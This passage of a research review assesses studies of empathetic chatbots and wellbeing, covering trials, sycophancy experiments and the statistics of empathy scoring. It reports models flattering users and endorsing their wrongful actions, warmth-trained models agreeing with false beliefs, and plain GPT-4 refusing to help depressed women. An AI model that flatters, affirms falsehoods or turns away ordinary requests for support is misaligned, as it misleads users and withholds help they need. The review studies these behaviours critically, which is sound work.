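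Random assignment would have spread bereavements evenly across the groups, but this survey was observational, so the researchers had to measure the differences between people and adjust for them. They adjusted for earlier wellbeing, age, gender and relationship status at the start, but couldn't adjust for everything that happened during the year.

They also lost 62.9% of the original participants, mainly because many had stopped using the website where they were recruited. Those who came back had been lighter users and had lower wellbeing at the start. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but they can't correct for what they don't know about the people who left. The survey would make heavy use look worse than it is if heavy users who were doing well were especially likely to drop out, and better than it is if those in serious trouble were.

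The survey is still useful evidence because its participants had chosen the chatbot themselves and used it as they liked, whereas people in the Replika trial were paid to chat every day. The link is too small and too open to other explanations to justify telling users that their chatbot will make them unhappy, but it does justify a longer trial that measures time spent with other people from the start.

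### Control, timing or design?

| Trial | Chatbot and length of use | Control | Wellbeing compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, 20 minutes | Hobby chat with GPT-4o | Slightly lower at once, no clear difference after two to three weeks |
| Heffner and colleagues | Chatbot, three 5-minute conversations | Short journal entries | Higher at once |
| Vowels and colleagues | Amanda, one session | Writing exercise | Almost no difference after two weeks |
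| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish, six weeks | Waiting list | More positive feelings and less loneliness, no difference in depression or anxiety |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot, four weeks of daily prompts | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms |

The table suggests that the results depend heavily on what the control group does. Both trials with a waiting list found benefits over several weeks, while the three that gave the control group something to do and measured wellbeing days or weeks later found none. If Vowels and colleagues had used a waiting list, the improvements in the Amanda group might have been credited to Amanda. The positive feelings of the students without Flourish might not have declined if they had kept a gratitude diary.

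But the two trials with waiting lists also tested purpose-built software over several weeks, so we can't tell from the table whether their results come from the choice of control or the software's design. Amanda is the best available test of whether design alone is enough, since it was instructed to behave like a therapist and still did no better than writing. The test is weak, though, because Amanda was a set of instructions for a single conversation, while Flourish remembers earlier conversations and prompts people to do things between them. Therabot's users also had clinical symptoms, so they had more room to improve than contented couples or a cross-section of the public.

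More use doesn't explain the difference. People in the Replika trial chatted for at least 200 minutes in total, while Cachia and colleagues estimate that students used Flourish for 5 to 20 minutes a week, or at most two hours over the whole trial. How people spent the time may matter more, since Flourish prompts users to do things like compliment a friend or go for a walk, while Replika mainly offers conversation.

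The two trials may not disagree, though. Flourish reduced loneliness by only about 0.17 standard deviations. A trial the size of the Replika one would detect an effect that small only about one time in five, so a null result would be likely even if Replika reduced loneliness just as much.

Timing also explains some of the mixed results. A lift in mood a few minutes after a conversation can disappear by the next day, so a follow-up weeks later would miss it. The follow-ups also measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues and Vowels and colleagues measured the remaining effect of a single conversation after two or three weeks. Cachia and colleagues measured students who still had the app, so their week-6 result doesn't show whether the benefit would last once students no longer had it.

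Researchers could test whether Flourish's purpose-built design improves wellbeing by randomly assigning students to Flourish, an ordinary chatbot running on the same model, the same activities on paper, or a waiting list, then surveying everyone again a month after taking the apps away. If wellbeing improved more with Flourish than on the waiting list, but no more than with the paper activities, the activities would explain the benefit. If it improved more with Flourish than with either the ordinary chatbot or the paper activities, that would be good evidence that the design of the conversations helped.

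## Studies in which empathy and outcomes came apart

A trial that measures only wellbeing can't show whether a chatbot's empathy had anything to do with the result. To find out, researchers have to measure both empathy and outcomes in the same people, or vary how empathetic the replies are and see whether the outcomes change. A few studies have done this, and in each, a different step between empathy and improved wellbeing failed.

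### More empathy from the chatbot, less loneliness with a stranger

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether a supportive chatbot could make new students less lonely. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow first-year they didn't know, chatting with a chatbot named Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Sam was instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks about things like feeling left out or lacking companionship, before the trial and on day 15.

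The researchers also analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But by the end, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by only about 2% among those who chatted with Sam and those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

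The chain from empathy to wellbeing holds for the daily ratings, which were about mood, but not for the final questionnaire, which was about companionship. The comfort Sam gave may have worn off by then, or it may never have affected loneliness, just as a funny film can cheer up a lonely student without giving her anyone to have lunch with.

With about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from Sam, such as Flourish's effect on loneliness. Petrova (2026) also points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. But the students who texted a peer had no more room to improve than the others, and their loneliness still fell.

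### Do people need to give support too?

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, thinks people feel less lonely when they can care for someone as well as be cared for. With a chatbot, she told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back". Her explanation fits the messages, in which students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards their human partners.

That difference is necessary for the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned the partner, and a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many ways besides needing support. Petrova reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, while Sam's users had no equivalent meeting. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group, and a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. They may have felt less lonely because they had gained a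 possible friend.

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, offers a different explanation in Fortune (2026). He thinks talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person, which could leave them lonely however much support they gave or received. The UBC result fits this explanation equally well.

An experiment with human partners could distinguish these explanations by varying what each person does. In some pairs, both students would talk about their problems and support each other. In the rest, one student would only talk and the other would only listen and respond. If people need to give support, the students who only talked should benefit about as little as Sam's users did, even though a person was listening. If they need to be known, the talkers should benefit and the listeners, who revealed nothing about themselves, should not.

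Researchers could also give one group the original Sam and another group a version that describes difficulties and asks for advice. If loneliness fell only with the second version, that would be good evidence for Li's explanation. A null result would be harder to interpret, since students may not feel that they are really helping a machine.

### A coach whose warmth went unnoticed

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's empathy while keeping the rest of it as constant as they could. They built three versions of a GPT-4o-based WhatsApp coach that encouraged inactive people to exercise more. The non-empathetic coach had instructions not to express empathy, and the standard coach relied on the model's usual warmth. The empathetic coach had an extra component that looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and prompted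 GPT-4o to respond in ways that health professionals use.

Each participant used one version for a week at a time and went through all three twice over six weeks. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between them, which is valuable in a study this small. Thirty-three people started, but 16 dropped out before trying every version, and other problems left only 13 for the analysis.

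Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the coaches' expressed empathy in 237 conversations using the EPITOME rubric. The non-empathetic coach scored significantly lower on all three parts than the standard and empathetic coaches, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other.

In this study, the empathy participants perceived did not reliably match the empathy the coaches expressed. Participants often failed to notice differences between the coaches, and some rated the non-empathetic coach as the most empathetic. One explained that they "did not really care about it being empathetic" because they wanted help to exercise.

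| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating of its empathy | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in steps per day over a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow its advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Change in intention over a week | −0.25 | −0.13 | +0.15 |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Participants reported more steps as the weeks went by, whichever coach they had. Every participant had a coach, so the study can't show whether coaching caused the rise.

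The evidence for a benefit comes from trends over the six weeks. Compared with the non-empathetic coach, the empathetic one went with a faster rise in people's intention to follow the advice (*p* = .031) and in their confidence that they could (*p* = .047). Both differences were 0.011 points per day on a five-point scale, which adds up to 0.011 × 42, or about 0.46 points, over six weeks. Average intention was still lowest with the empathetic coach. Intentions were declining with the non-empathetic coach, so the empathetic coach may have kept people from losing interest instead of making them keener. (The paper gives the decline as 0.09 points a day. This looks like a misprint, because it would take almost four points off a five-point scale in six weeks.)

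Two results with *p*-values this close to .05 could easily be due to chance in a study with so many outcomes. The pattern of drop-outs could easily be due to chance too. Half of the people who dropped out did so after a conversation with the non-empathetic coach, a third after the standard one and a sixth after the empathetic one. Li and colleagues report 18 drop-outs, which would make those shares nine, six and three people. If people were equally likely to drop out after each coach, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time.

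Li and colleagues also found that people thought a coach's suggestions were more useful when Gemini had scored the conversation higher for emotional reactions (a correlation of 0.25). But someone who reports a good week of walking is likely both to get warm praise from the coach and to think well of its advice, so the praise may not have caused the good opinion.

The researchers suggest that warmth can motivate people who don't consciously notice it, much as a friendly tone can make an argument more persuasive to someone who isn't paying close attention. They didn't test this explanation. The empathetic coach could also prolong conversations by asking further questions, so any benefit might come from the extra time participants spent thinking about exercise. One participant generally liked the empathetic version but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was stressed.

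Another participant asked the coach how it felt about helping others and whether repeating itself made it stressed or tired. At least some people try to look after a chatbot, which makes a version of Sam that asks for support less far-fetched.

### Equally understood, but not equally comforted

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot trial with Afghan women that distinguishes feeling understood from feeling comforted. It randomly assigned 60 women to three groups of 20. One group talked for an hour to GPT-4 without special instructions. Another talked to a "supportive listener", GPT-4 instructed to listen attentively, use simple and empathetic language, and avoid judgment and pushy questions. The third group went on a waiting list.

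The women completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (0 to 42) before the conversation and a week after it. After the conversation, those who had talked to a chatbot also rated its empathy on two subscales, each from −24 to 24. "Empathic understanding" covers whether the chatbot seemed to understand them, and "empathic response" covers things like comfort, encouragement and praise.

| | Supportive listener | Plain GPT-4 | Waiting list |
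|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms before | 19.65 | 17.35 | 18.55 |
| Symptoms a week after | 17.05 | 20.50 | 20.20 |
| Change in symptoms | −2.60 | +3.15 | +1.65 |
| Empathic understanding | 13.00 | 12.90 | – |
| Empathic response | 12.00 | 7.40 | – |

The women found the two chatbots equally understanding, but they rated the supportive listener's responses as significantly more empathic, and symptoms fell only among the women who used it. A single empathy score combining the two subscales would have obscured this difference. The equal scores for understanding make sense because both chatbots were the same model and presumably inferred much the same things about the women, although their different instructions changed how they used those inferences.

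Compared with the waiting list, the supportive listener lowered symptoms by 4.25 points (2.60 + 1.65). Part of this difference may have arisen because the supportive-listener group began with the worst symptoms, and unusually high scores tend to fall on their own. Comparing only the final scores gives a difference of 3.15 points.

Symptoms rose by 3.15 points in the plain GPT-4 group, which Sahab and colleagues attribute to the model's less empathic responses. Symptoms also rose by 1.65 points in the waiting-list group, so the estimated effect of plain GPT-4 was 1.50 points. With 20 women in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 5 points, so the trial doesn't show that plain GPT-4 made symptoms worse.

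It is also unclear which of the instructions helped. When women said they felt depressed, plain GPT-4 replied that it was sorry but "unable to provide the help that you need", and told them to talk to a professional or someone they trusted. That is poor advice in a country with very few psychologists, where many people consider it unacceptable to discuss such problems even with family. The supportive listener also recommended professional help, but offered to keep talking. The difference in symptoms could come from the warmer wording, the offer to keep talking, or the absence of a refusal. An experiment could test whether the warmer wording mattered by having plain GPT-4 continue the conversation in a neutral tone.

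The researchers also found that symptoms improved more when the chatbot and the woman used small words, such as pronouns and articles, at similar rates (a correlation of −0.35 with the change in symptoms). They calculated this across both chatbot groups combined. In the supportive-listener group, language was more similar and symptoms improved more, so the correlation could appear even if similar language made no difference within either group.

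### Suggestions that worked better than sympathy

The experiments so far compare whole chatbots, but psychologists at Manchester and Durham changed the content of individual messages. In five studies with 1,233 participants, they compared comforting messages written by people with ones from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The messages responded to everyday situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports that the AI messages seemed more supportive than the human ones when the situation involved anger or fear, and left people feeling more positive. For sadness, the two worked equally well.

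The researchers then considered emotional validation as one possible reason. This means acknowledging someone's feelings with a sentence such as "I totally understand why you feel sad". Adding or removing it did not change how helpful the messages were. Messages from both people and AI were more helpful when they made specific suggestions, such as breathing techniques, practical next steps and step-by-step ways to think about the situation differently.

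The preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* reports 196 participants in its experiment on validation and 188 in its experiment on suggestions. Samples of this size could miss a small benefit from validation. The experiments still provide better evidence about causes than the coaching study or the Afghan pilot, because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

An earlier version of *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* reports that people felt better after messages they perceived as more supportive, even though validation didn't predict improvement. Similarly, in psychotherapy, clients' ratings of empathy predict outcomes, but therapists' habit of reflecting feelings back does not. People may feel as supported by a good suggestion as by a kind sentence. But perceived support need not be the cause of the improvement, because people who already feel better may rate the message more generously.

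An older result seems to contradict this. In research described by Medical Xpress (2024), AI replies were associated with more hope and less distress, although the AI avoided the practical suggestions that people tended to make. The results may differ partly because the studies define suggestions differently. "Breathe out for longer than you breathe in" helps someone manage a feeling, while "ask your manager for the next vacancy" is meant to solve the problem that caused it. The Manchester and Durham researchers include both kinds in "actionable support". A study that offered each kind separately could show whether people benefit from both.

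These experiments measured how people felt after reading a message about a situation the researchers supplied, such as missing a promotion. Participants couldn't act on advice about something that hadn't happened to them, so part of the benefit may have come from just having a plan. Specific suggestions may help people feel better in the moment without helping them over the following weeks, which would fit the lack of a later benefit from GPT-4o's advice in the AI Security Institute's trial.

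Sarah Walker, one of the Durham researchers, points out another difference between a chatbot's suggestion and a friend's. She says of human supporters, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it." If she is right, the same advice could do more for someone's loneliness when it comes from a person who will keep them company.

### Advice that people prefer

Replies sometimes win approval by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) examines it in personal advice, where a model can be sycophantic by endorsing what a user has done.

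The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. Two thousand of the test messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions more often than human advisers did, by 47 percentage points.

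Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarises the published results as models endorsing users "49% more often than humans". This figure is probably the average of those two differences, which would make it a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a 49% increase. The human endorsement rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, so a percentage increase can't be calculated for them.

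Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read a conflict from the forum, imagined they were the writer, and received either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. Afterward, everyone answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

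| Difference with the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the published version, which had more than 2,400 participants, people rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, so they don't seem to have recognised the flattery.

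The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. This might explain why users became less willing to make amends, but the finding came from an exploratory analysis. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people sycophantic replies that either include or leave out the other person's likely feelings.

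These experiments measured approval, not perceived empathy, but the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the nurse asks whether she was wrong to shout at her brother for not visiting their mother. Many raters would like a reply that calls her anger understandable because she has been handling everything alone. That reply could also make her less likely to phone him when she needs someone to take their mother to the next appointment.

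It is less clear whether sycophancy leaves people worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do but did not follow up to see whether they apologised or how the relationship fared. For participants' own conflicts, the researchers asked for ambiguous cases and had no independent verdict on who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Everyone also got advice from a model, so the non-sycophantic model may have caused part of the difference by persuading people to make amends.

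Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to give warmer replies and then tested them on questions with checkable answers, including medical ones. They reported error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Models retrained to sound colder did not lose accuracy in the same way, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result.

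Training the model to express empathy made its answers less accurate, so the problem arose before those answers could affect anyone. The experiment doesn't show that warmth and accuracy must conflict, since developers could reward both during training. It also didn't measure how warm but wrong answers affected the people who received them.

### Help that people don't notice

In *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress*, Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the New York bar examination. Examinees tended to feel less depressed when their partner reported giving support that they had not reported receiving. They tended to feel worse when they noticed the support. The cause is uncertain, because partners may give more obvious support when someone is visibly struggling.

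In *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress*, Bolger and Amarel (2007) described experiments in which women who expected to give a speech got help from another student, who was secretly working with the researchers. The women were less distressed when the help was too indirect for them to recognise as help than when the student offered it openly. Bolger and Amarel argued that this was because open help can make people feel that others doubt their ability to cope.

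This differs from the coaching study, where participants knew they were getting help with exercise but didn't notice the warmth of its wording. Bolger's explanation is about hiding the help itself, so it doesn't predict that a coach's unnoticed warmth will motivate anyone. It might even predict that the non-empathetic coach would do better, since sympathy after a missed walk draws attention to the failure.

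A closer parallel would be a chatbot that gives unrequested help without drawing attention to it. The nurse's chatbot could infer that she needs a quick answer and add a deadline to her email without comment. Or it could add the same deadline and explain that she seems too overwhelmed to have thought of it. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of these versions and ask how capable and how stressed they feel afterwards. People may mind open help less from a machine because it has no opinion of them to worry about, but this is an untested guess.

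### What the experiments support

| Explanation | What researchers varied | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| People need to give support to feel less lonely | A human partner, a chatbot or a journal | Conjecture, because the partners differed in many ways |
| Unnoticed warmth motivates people | The empathy of a coach | Conjecture, based on weak trends in 13 people |
| Comforting responses reduce anxiety and depression | A whole set of instructions to GPT-4 | Some support for the instructions together, none for comfort alone |
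| Specific suggestions help more than validation | Suggestions and validation, separately | Experimental support for feelings right after a message |
| Agreement wins approval and weakens the wish to make amends | Whether the model endorsed the user | Experimental support for opinions and intentions |
| Training for warmth makes models less accurate | The warmth of the training examples | Experimental support in five models |
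| Help works better when people don't notice it | Whether a student helped openly or indirectly | Experimental support between people, untested with chatbots |

The best-supported explanations of how people respond cover only the minutes around a conversation or a stressful event. Explanations of changes over days or weeks are much weaker, because those studies changed several things at once or had very few participants. Developers therefore have good reason to test whether a chatbot gives specific suggestions and whether it agrees too readily, but it would be premature to redesign a companion chatbot to ask lonely users for support.

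## Why an empathy score can stay flat while other measures move

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Many said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim by using a model to score replies from GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The empathy scores hardly differed, but the newer models scored higher for detecting crises and lower for the safety of their advice. The researchers concluded that users had noticed a change in how the models handle risk and mistaken it for a loss of empathy.

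That conclusion depends on reading a flat empathy score as evidence that empathy stayed the same, which it might not be.

### Fourteen scripted conversations

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios of ten user messages each. Eight are about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. In the other six, the user treats the chatbot as a companion. One is a lonely retiree who is coming to depend on it, and another uses guilt to press it for medical advice. Keeman and Keeman ran every scenario five times with each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. (They included o4-mini by accident, after a configuration error, and kept the results.)

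The judge read the conversation up to each reply and scored the reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions. It also combined the scores into a weighted total, in which crisis detection counts most because missing a danger sign is the most serious error. The table shows the average scores.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
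| Empathy | Attunement to the user's emotions, validation | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | Accurate facts, suitable referrals | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | A stable persona | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | Recognising danger signs and escalating | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | Avoiding harmful advice and leaving some questions to professionals | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | <0.001 |
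| Boundary safety | An appropriate relationship between person and AI | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The result that most concerned Keeman and Keeman came from a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Early replies could matter most in a real emergency, but GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 on the second and third messages, while the teenager was still explaining what was wrong. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 on every message. GPT-4o did better once the danger was explicit, so its average for the whole conversation was 6.76, which looks mediocre rather than alarming.

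All six scores rate the model's replies. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so nobody in these conversations could feel better or worse because of what the model wrote. Keeman and Keeman say that the trade-off between detecting crises and giving safe advice has "real consequences for vulnerable users", but their study didn't involve users or measure anyone's wellbeing.

Some of the differences between models could either help or harm users. The rubric takes points off for advice that should come from a professional, and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety in the panic-attack scenario, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. The lower score reflects a real danger if GPT-5-mini told someone to stop their medication, but the user may have been better off if it explained a breathing exercise, since specific suggestions helped people in the Manchester and Durham experiments.

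The judge is part of EmpathyC, a platform run by Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. Nobody had yet checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. The company could gain from a finding that developers need to measure several kinds of psychological safety. But the researchers had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, and they reported that it did not.

### The GPT-4o that people missed

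Keeman and Keeman tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the people who protested in 2026 had probably been talking to a later one. The August 2024 version scored less than half as high as the March 2025 version in SAGE, the test with simulated users, so an empathy test of the older version may reveal little about the chatbot that people were mourning. Many of the protesters were also comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5, which had replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, rather than with GPT-5-mini.

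The users also described perceived empathy, while the judge scored expressed empathy. Kumar and colleagues found almost no agreement between experts and recipients about the same replies, so a user could feel less understood by GPT-5-mini even if every expert gave it full marks. A rubric score of 9 doesn't make a person wrong about feeling less understood, although Keeman and Keeman call the users' complaint "misdiagnosed".

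### Showing that two scores are equal

The *p*-value for empathy was 0.115, and researchers usually claim a difference only if it is below 0.05. This doesn't show that the models are equally empathetic, because a study with three conversations per model would probably get a *p*-value above 0.05 even if the models differed greatly.

A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that two models' scores are practically the same. They first choose a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. Then they run two tests, one to reject the possibility that the first model is ahead by the margin or more, and one to reject the possibility that the second model is. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

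Keeman and Keeman didn't report an equivalence test, but their published figures are enough for an approximate one. The standard deviations of the empathy scores were 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, with 70 conversations each. The 90% interval for GPT-5-mini's lead is:

$$(8.83 - 8.73) \pm 1.66\sqrt{\frac{0.73^2}{70} + \frac{0.63^2}{70}} = 0.10 \pm 0.19$$

The interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29. The two models are equivalent with a margin of half a point, only just pass with 0.3, and fail with 0.2. The other two pairs also pass at 0.3. A researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because anyone can find one that passes afterwards. Still, half a point on a ten-point scale would have been a defensible choice, and the interval allows only a very small decline of the kind users reported.

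This result supports Keeman and Keeman's conclusion better than their own *p*-value does, but only for these 14 scenarios. Five runs of one scenario are not five independent samples of what people bring to a chatbot, and we can't conclude from 14 scenarios that the models are equal in others.

The paper's own breakdown also complicates the claim that empathy stayed the same. In the eight mental-health scenarios, GPT-4o averaged 8.80, o4-mini 8.92 and GPT-5-mini 8.91, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.023). With so many comparisons, this could be a chance result. If the difference is real, it favours the newer models, but it is probably too small for anyone to notice and could fall well inside a sensible margin for treating the scores as equivalent.

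### When the scale runs out

An equivalence test compares only the scores a judge gives, and a ceiling effect can make those scores equal even when the replies aren't equally empathetic. Suppose a judge would give one model's replies 9.5 and another's 11 if the scale had no upper limit. On a scale that stops at 10, the second model gets 10, so the difference shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5. If the scores without a limit were 10.5 and 12, both models would get 10 and the difference would disappear.

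In Keeman and Keeman's study, the median empathy score was 9.0 for all three models, and GPT-4o's average was only 1.27 points below the maximum. If the judge rarely gives more than a 9, the models had even less room to improve than that gap suggests. The relationship chatbot Amanda had no room at all, because it got the top empathy score in every conversation.

A ceiling can even reverse the order of two models when one is less consistent than the other:

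| | What its replies deserve | True average | Average on a scale that stops at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 7 half the time, 12 half the time | 9.50 | 8.50 |
| Steady model | 8.75 every time | 8.75 | 8.75 |

The uneven model is more empathetic on average, but its best replies lose two points each and its worst replies lose nothing.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users protested because GPT-4o was less predictable and occasionally produced strikingly attuned replies that people remembered, while GPT-5-mini was reliably good but never memorable. If they are right, their scale is badly suited to testing the users' claim, because it would score the replies users valued no higher than ones that were merely good.

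There is little evidence that they are right, and no one asked users which replies they remembered. GPT-4o's empathy scores were only slightly more spread out than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's were more spread out than either. Keeman and Keeman reply that o4-mini had no such following because few ordinary users talked to it. But GPT-4o's average was below its median, which would happen if its spread came mainly from poor conversations, or if the scale's maximum had limited the scores of its best ones. We can't tell which from the averages.

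### Noise in the score

Random error in a measure can hide a real relationship. Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If a scale has a reliability of 0.6, 40% of the variation comes from random error, caused by things like tired raters or ambiguous questions.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who feel more understood by a chatbot end up with better moods. The true correlation is 0.50. The empathy questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and the mood scale 0.8. If their errors are unrelated, the researcher should expect to find:

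$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8} = 0.50 \times 0.69 \approx 0.35$$

If a correlation of 0.50 between perceived empathy and mood were measured as 0.35, perceived empathy would appear to account for 12% of the variation in mood instead of 25%. In a study of 30 people, 0.50 would be statistically significant but 0.35 would not, so the researcher might report that perceived empathy and mood were unrelated.

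Random error also spreads out the scores, so the difference between two groups is smaller in standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.6, a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations would appear as about 0.23.

Random error is probably not the main problem in Keeman and Keeman's study, because each conversation's score is an average of ten replies, so some of the error in the individual scores will cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove an error the judge makes every time. If the judge gives a 9 to any reply that includes "That sounds really hard", any number of such replies will average 9, whether or not the model understood the user. The judge would still be very reliable, because it would give the same scores if it rated the replies again. Keeman and Keeman cite a study in which apologetic wording flipped model judges' preferences about safety by up to 98%, so a judge that rewards stock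 phrases is a realistic concern.

### Too few people to notice

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size and a true difference of *d* standard deviations, the number of people each group needs is about:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires 15.7 / 0.01, or roughly 1,600 people per group. Detecting a difference half that size would require four times as many.

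Most trials of chatbots and wellbeing are far smaller than this. The University of British Columbia's trial, with about 100 students in each group, had only about a one-in-nine chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. An effect of that size would be hard to see in any one student, but it could be worth having if a chatbot produced it for millions of users at almost no cost.

With 70 conversations per model, Keeman and Keeman had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on the empathy score. They could easily have missed a smaller difference. But it seems unlikely that thousands of people protested over a change of a tenth or a fifth of a point, so low power is a poor explanation for why the scores didn't match the complaints.

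Running each scenario 500 times would give a very precise comparison of the models, but only on the same 14 scripts, so it would not make up for the lack of variety in the scenarios.

### A gain and a loss in one number

A weighted total can stay flat even when some of its parts change clearly, as Keeman and Keeman's did from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. Crisis detection rose by 0.79, which added 0.24 to the total at a weight of 30%. Advice safety fell by 0.42, which subtracted 0.08 at a weight of 20%. The other four dimensions together subtracted another 0.03, so the total rose by only about 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

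The weights determine how much of the change shows up in the total. If advice safety had counted for 30% and crisis detection for 20%, both models would have had a total of 9.20. A hospital that compared only the totals would have concluded that swapping one model for the other wouldn't change the risk.

A wellbeing score can hide opposite changes in the same way. Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, describes experiments that Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria published in *Psychology & Marketing*. They asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and turning to a digital friend. Some read about a chatbot that responded with empathy, and the rest about one that gave generic replies. The students then rated how they expected to feel.

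Those who read about the emotionally intelligent chatbot expected better psychological wellbeing, such as happiness and a sense of purpose, but worse social wellbeing, meaning their connection to friends, family and community. The researchers attribute both changes to perceived closeness. They suggest that a student who feels close to the chatbot is comforted by it and has less reason to seek out anyone else.

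A second experiment, with 350 students, added augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world. Students in the augmented reality groups watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room, according to a later article, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026). This setup strengthened both effects of the emotionally intelligent chatbot.

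Suppose each kind of wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100 and a researcher averages the two. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern the students reported:

| Imagined chatbot | Psychological | Social | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low emotional intelligence, text | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| High emotional intelligence, text | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| High emotional intelligence, augmented reality | 65 | 35 | 50 |

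The average stays at 50 even as the effects grow, so a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that emotional intelligence made no difference.

The experiments illustrate how opposing effects can cancel out, but they are weaker evidence of harm. The students never used the chatbots they rated, and people often misjudge how something will affect them. A student who reads about a very caring chatbot may also guess that the researchers are interested in isolation, and answer accordingly. Students' expectations fall well short of supporting the headline that such chatbots "destroy" social ties.

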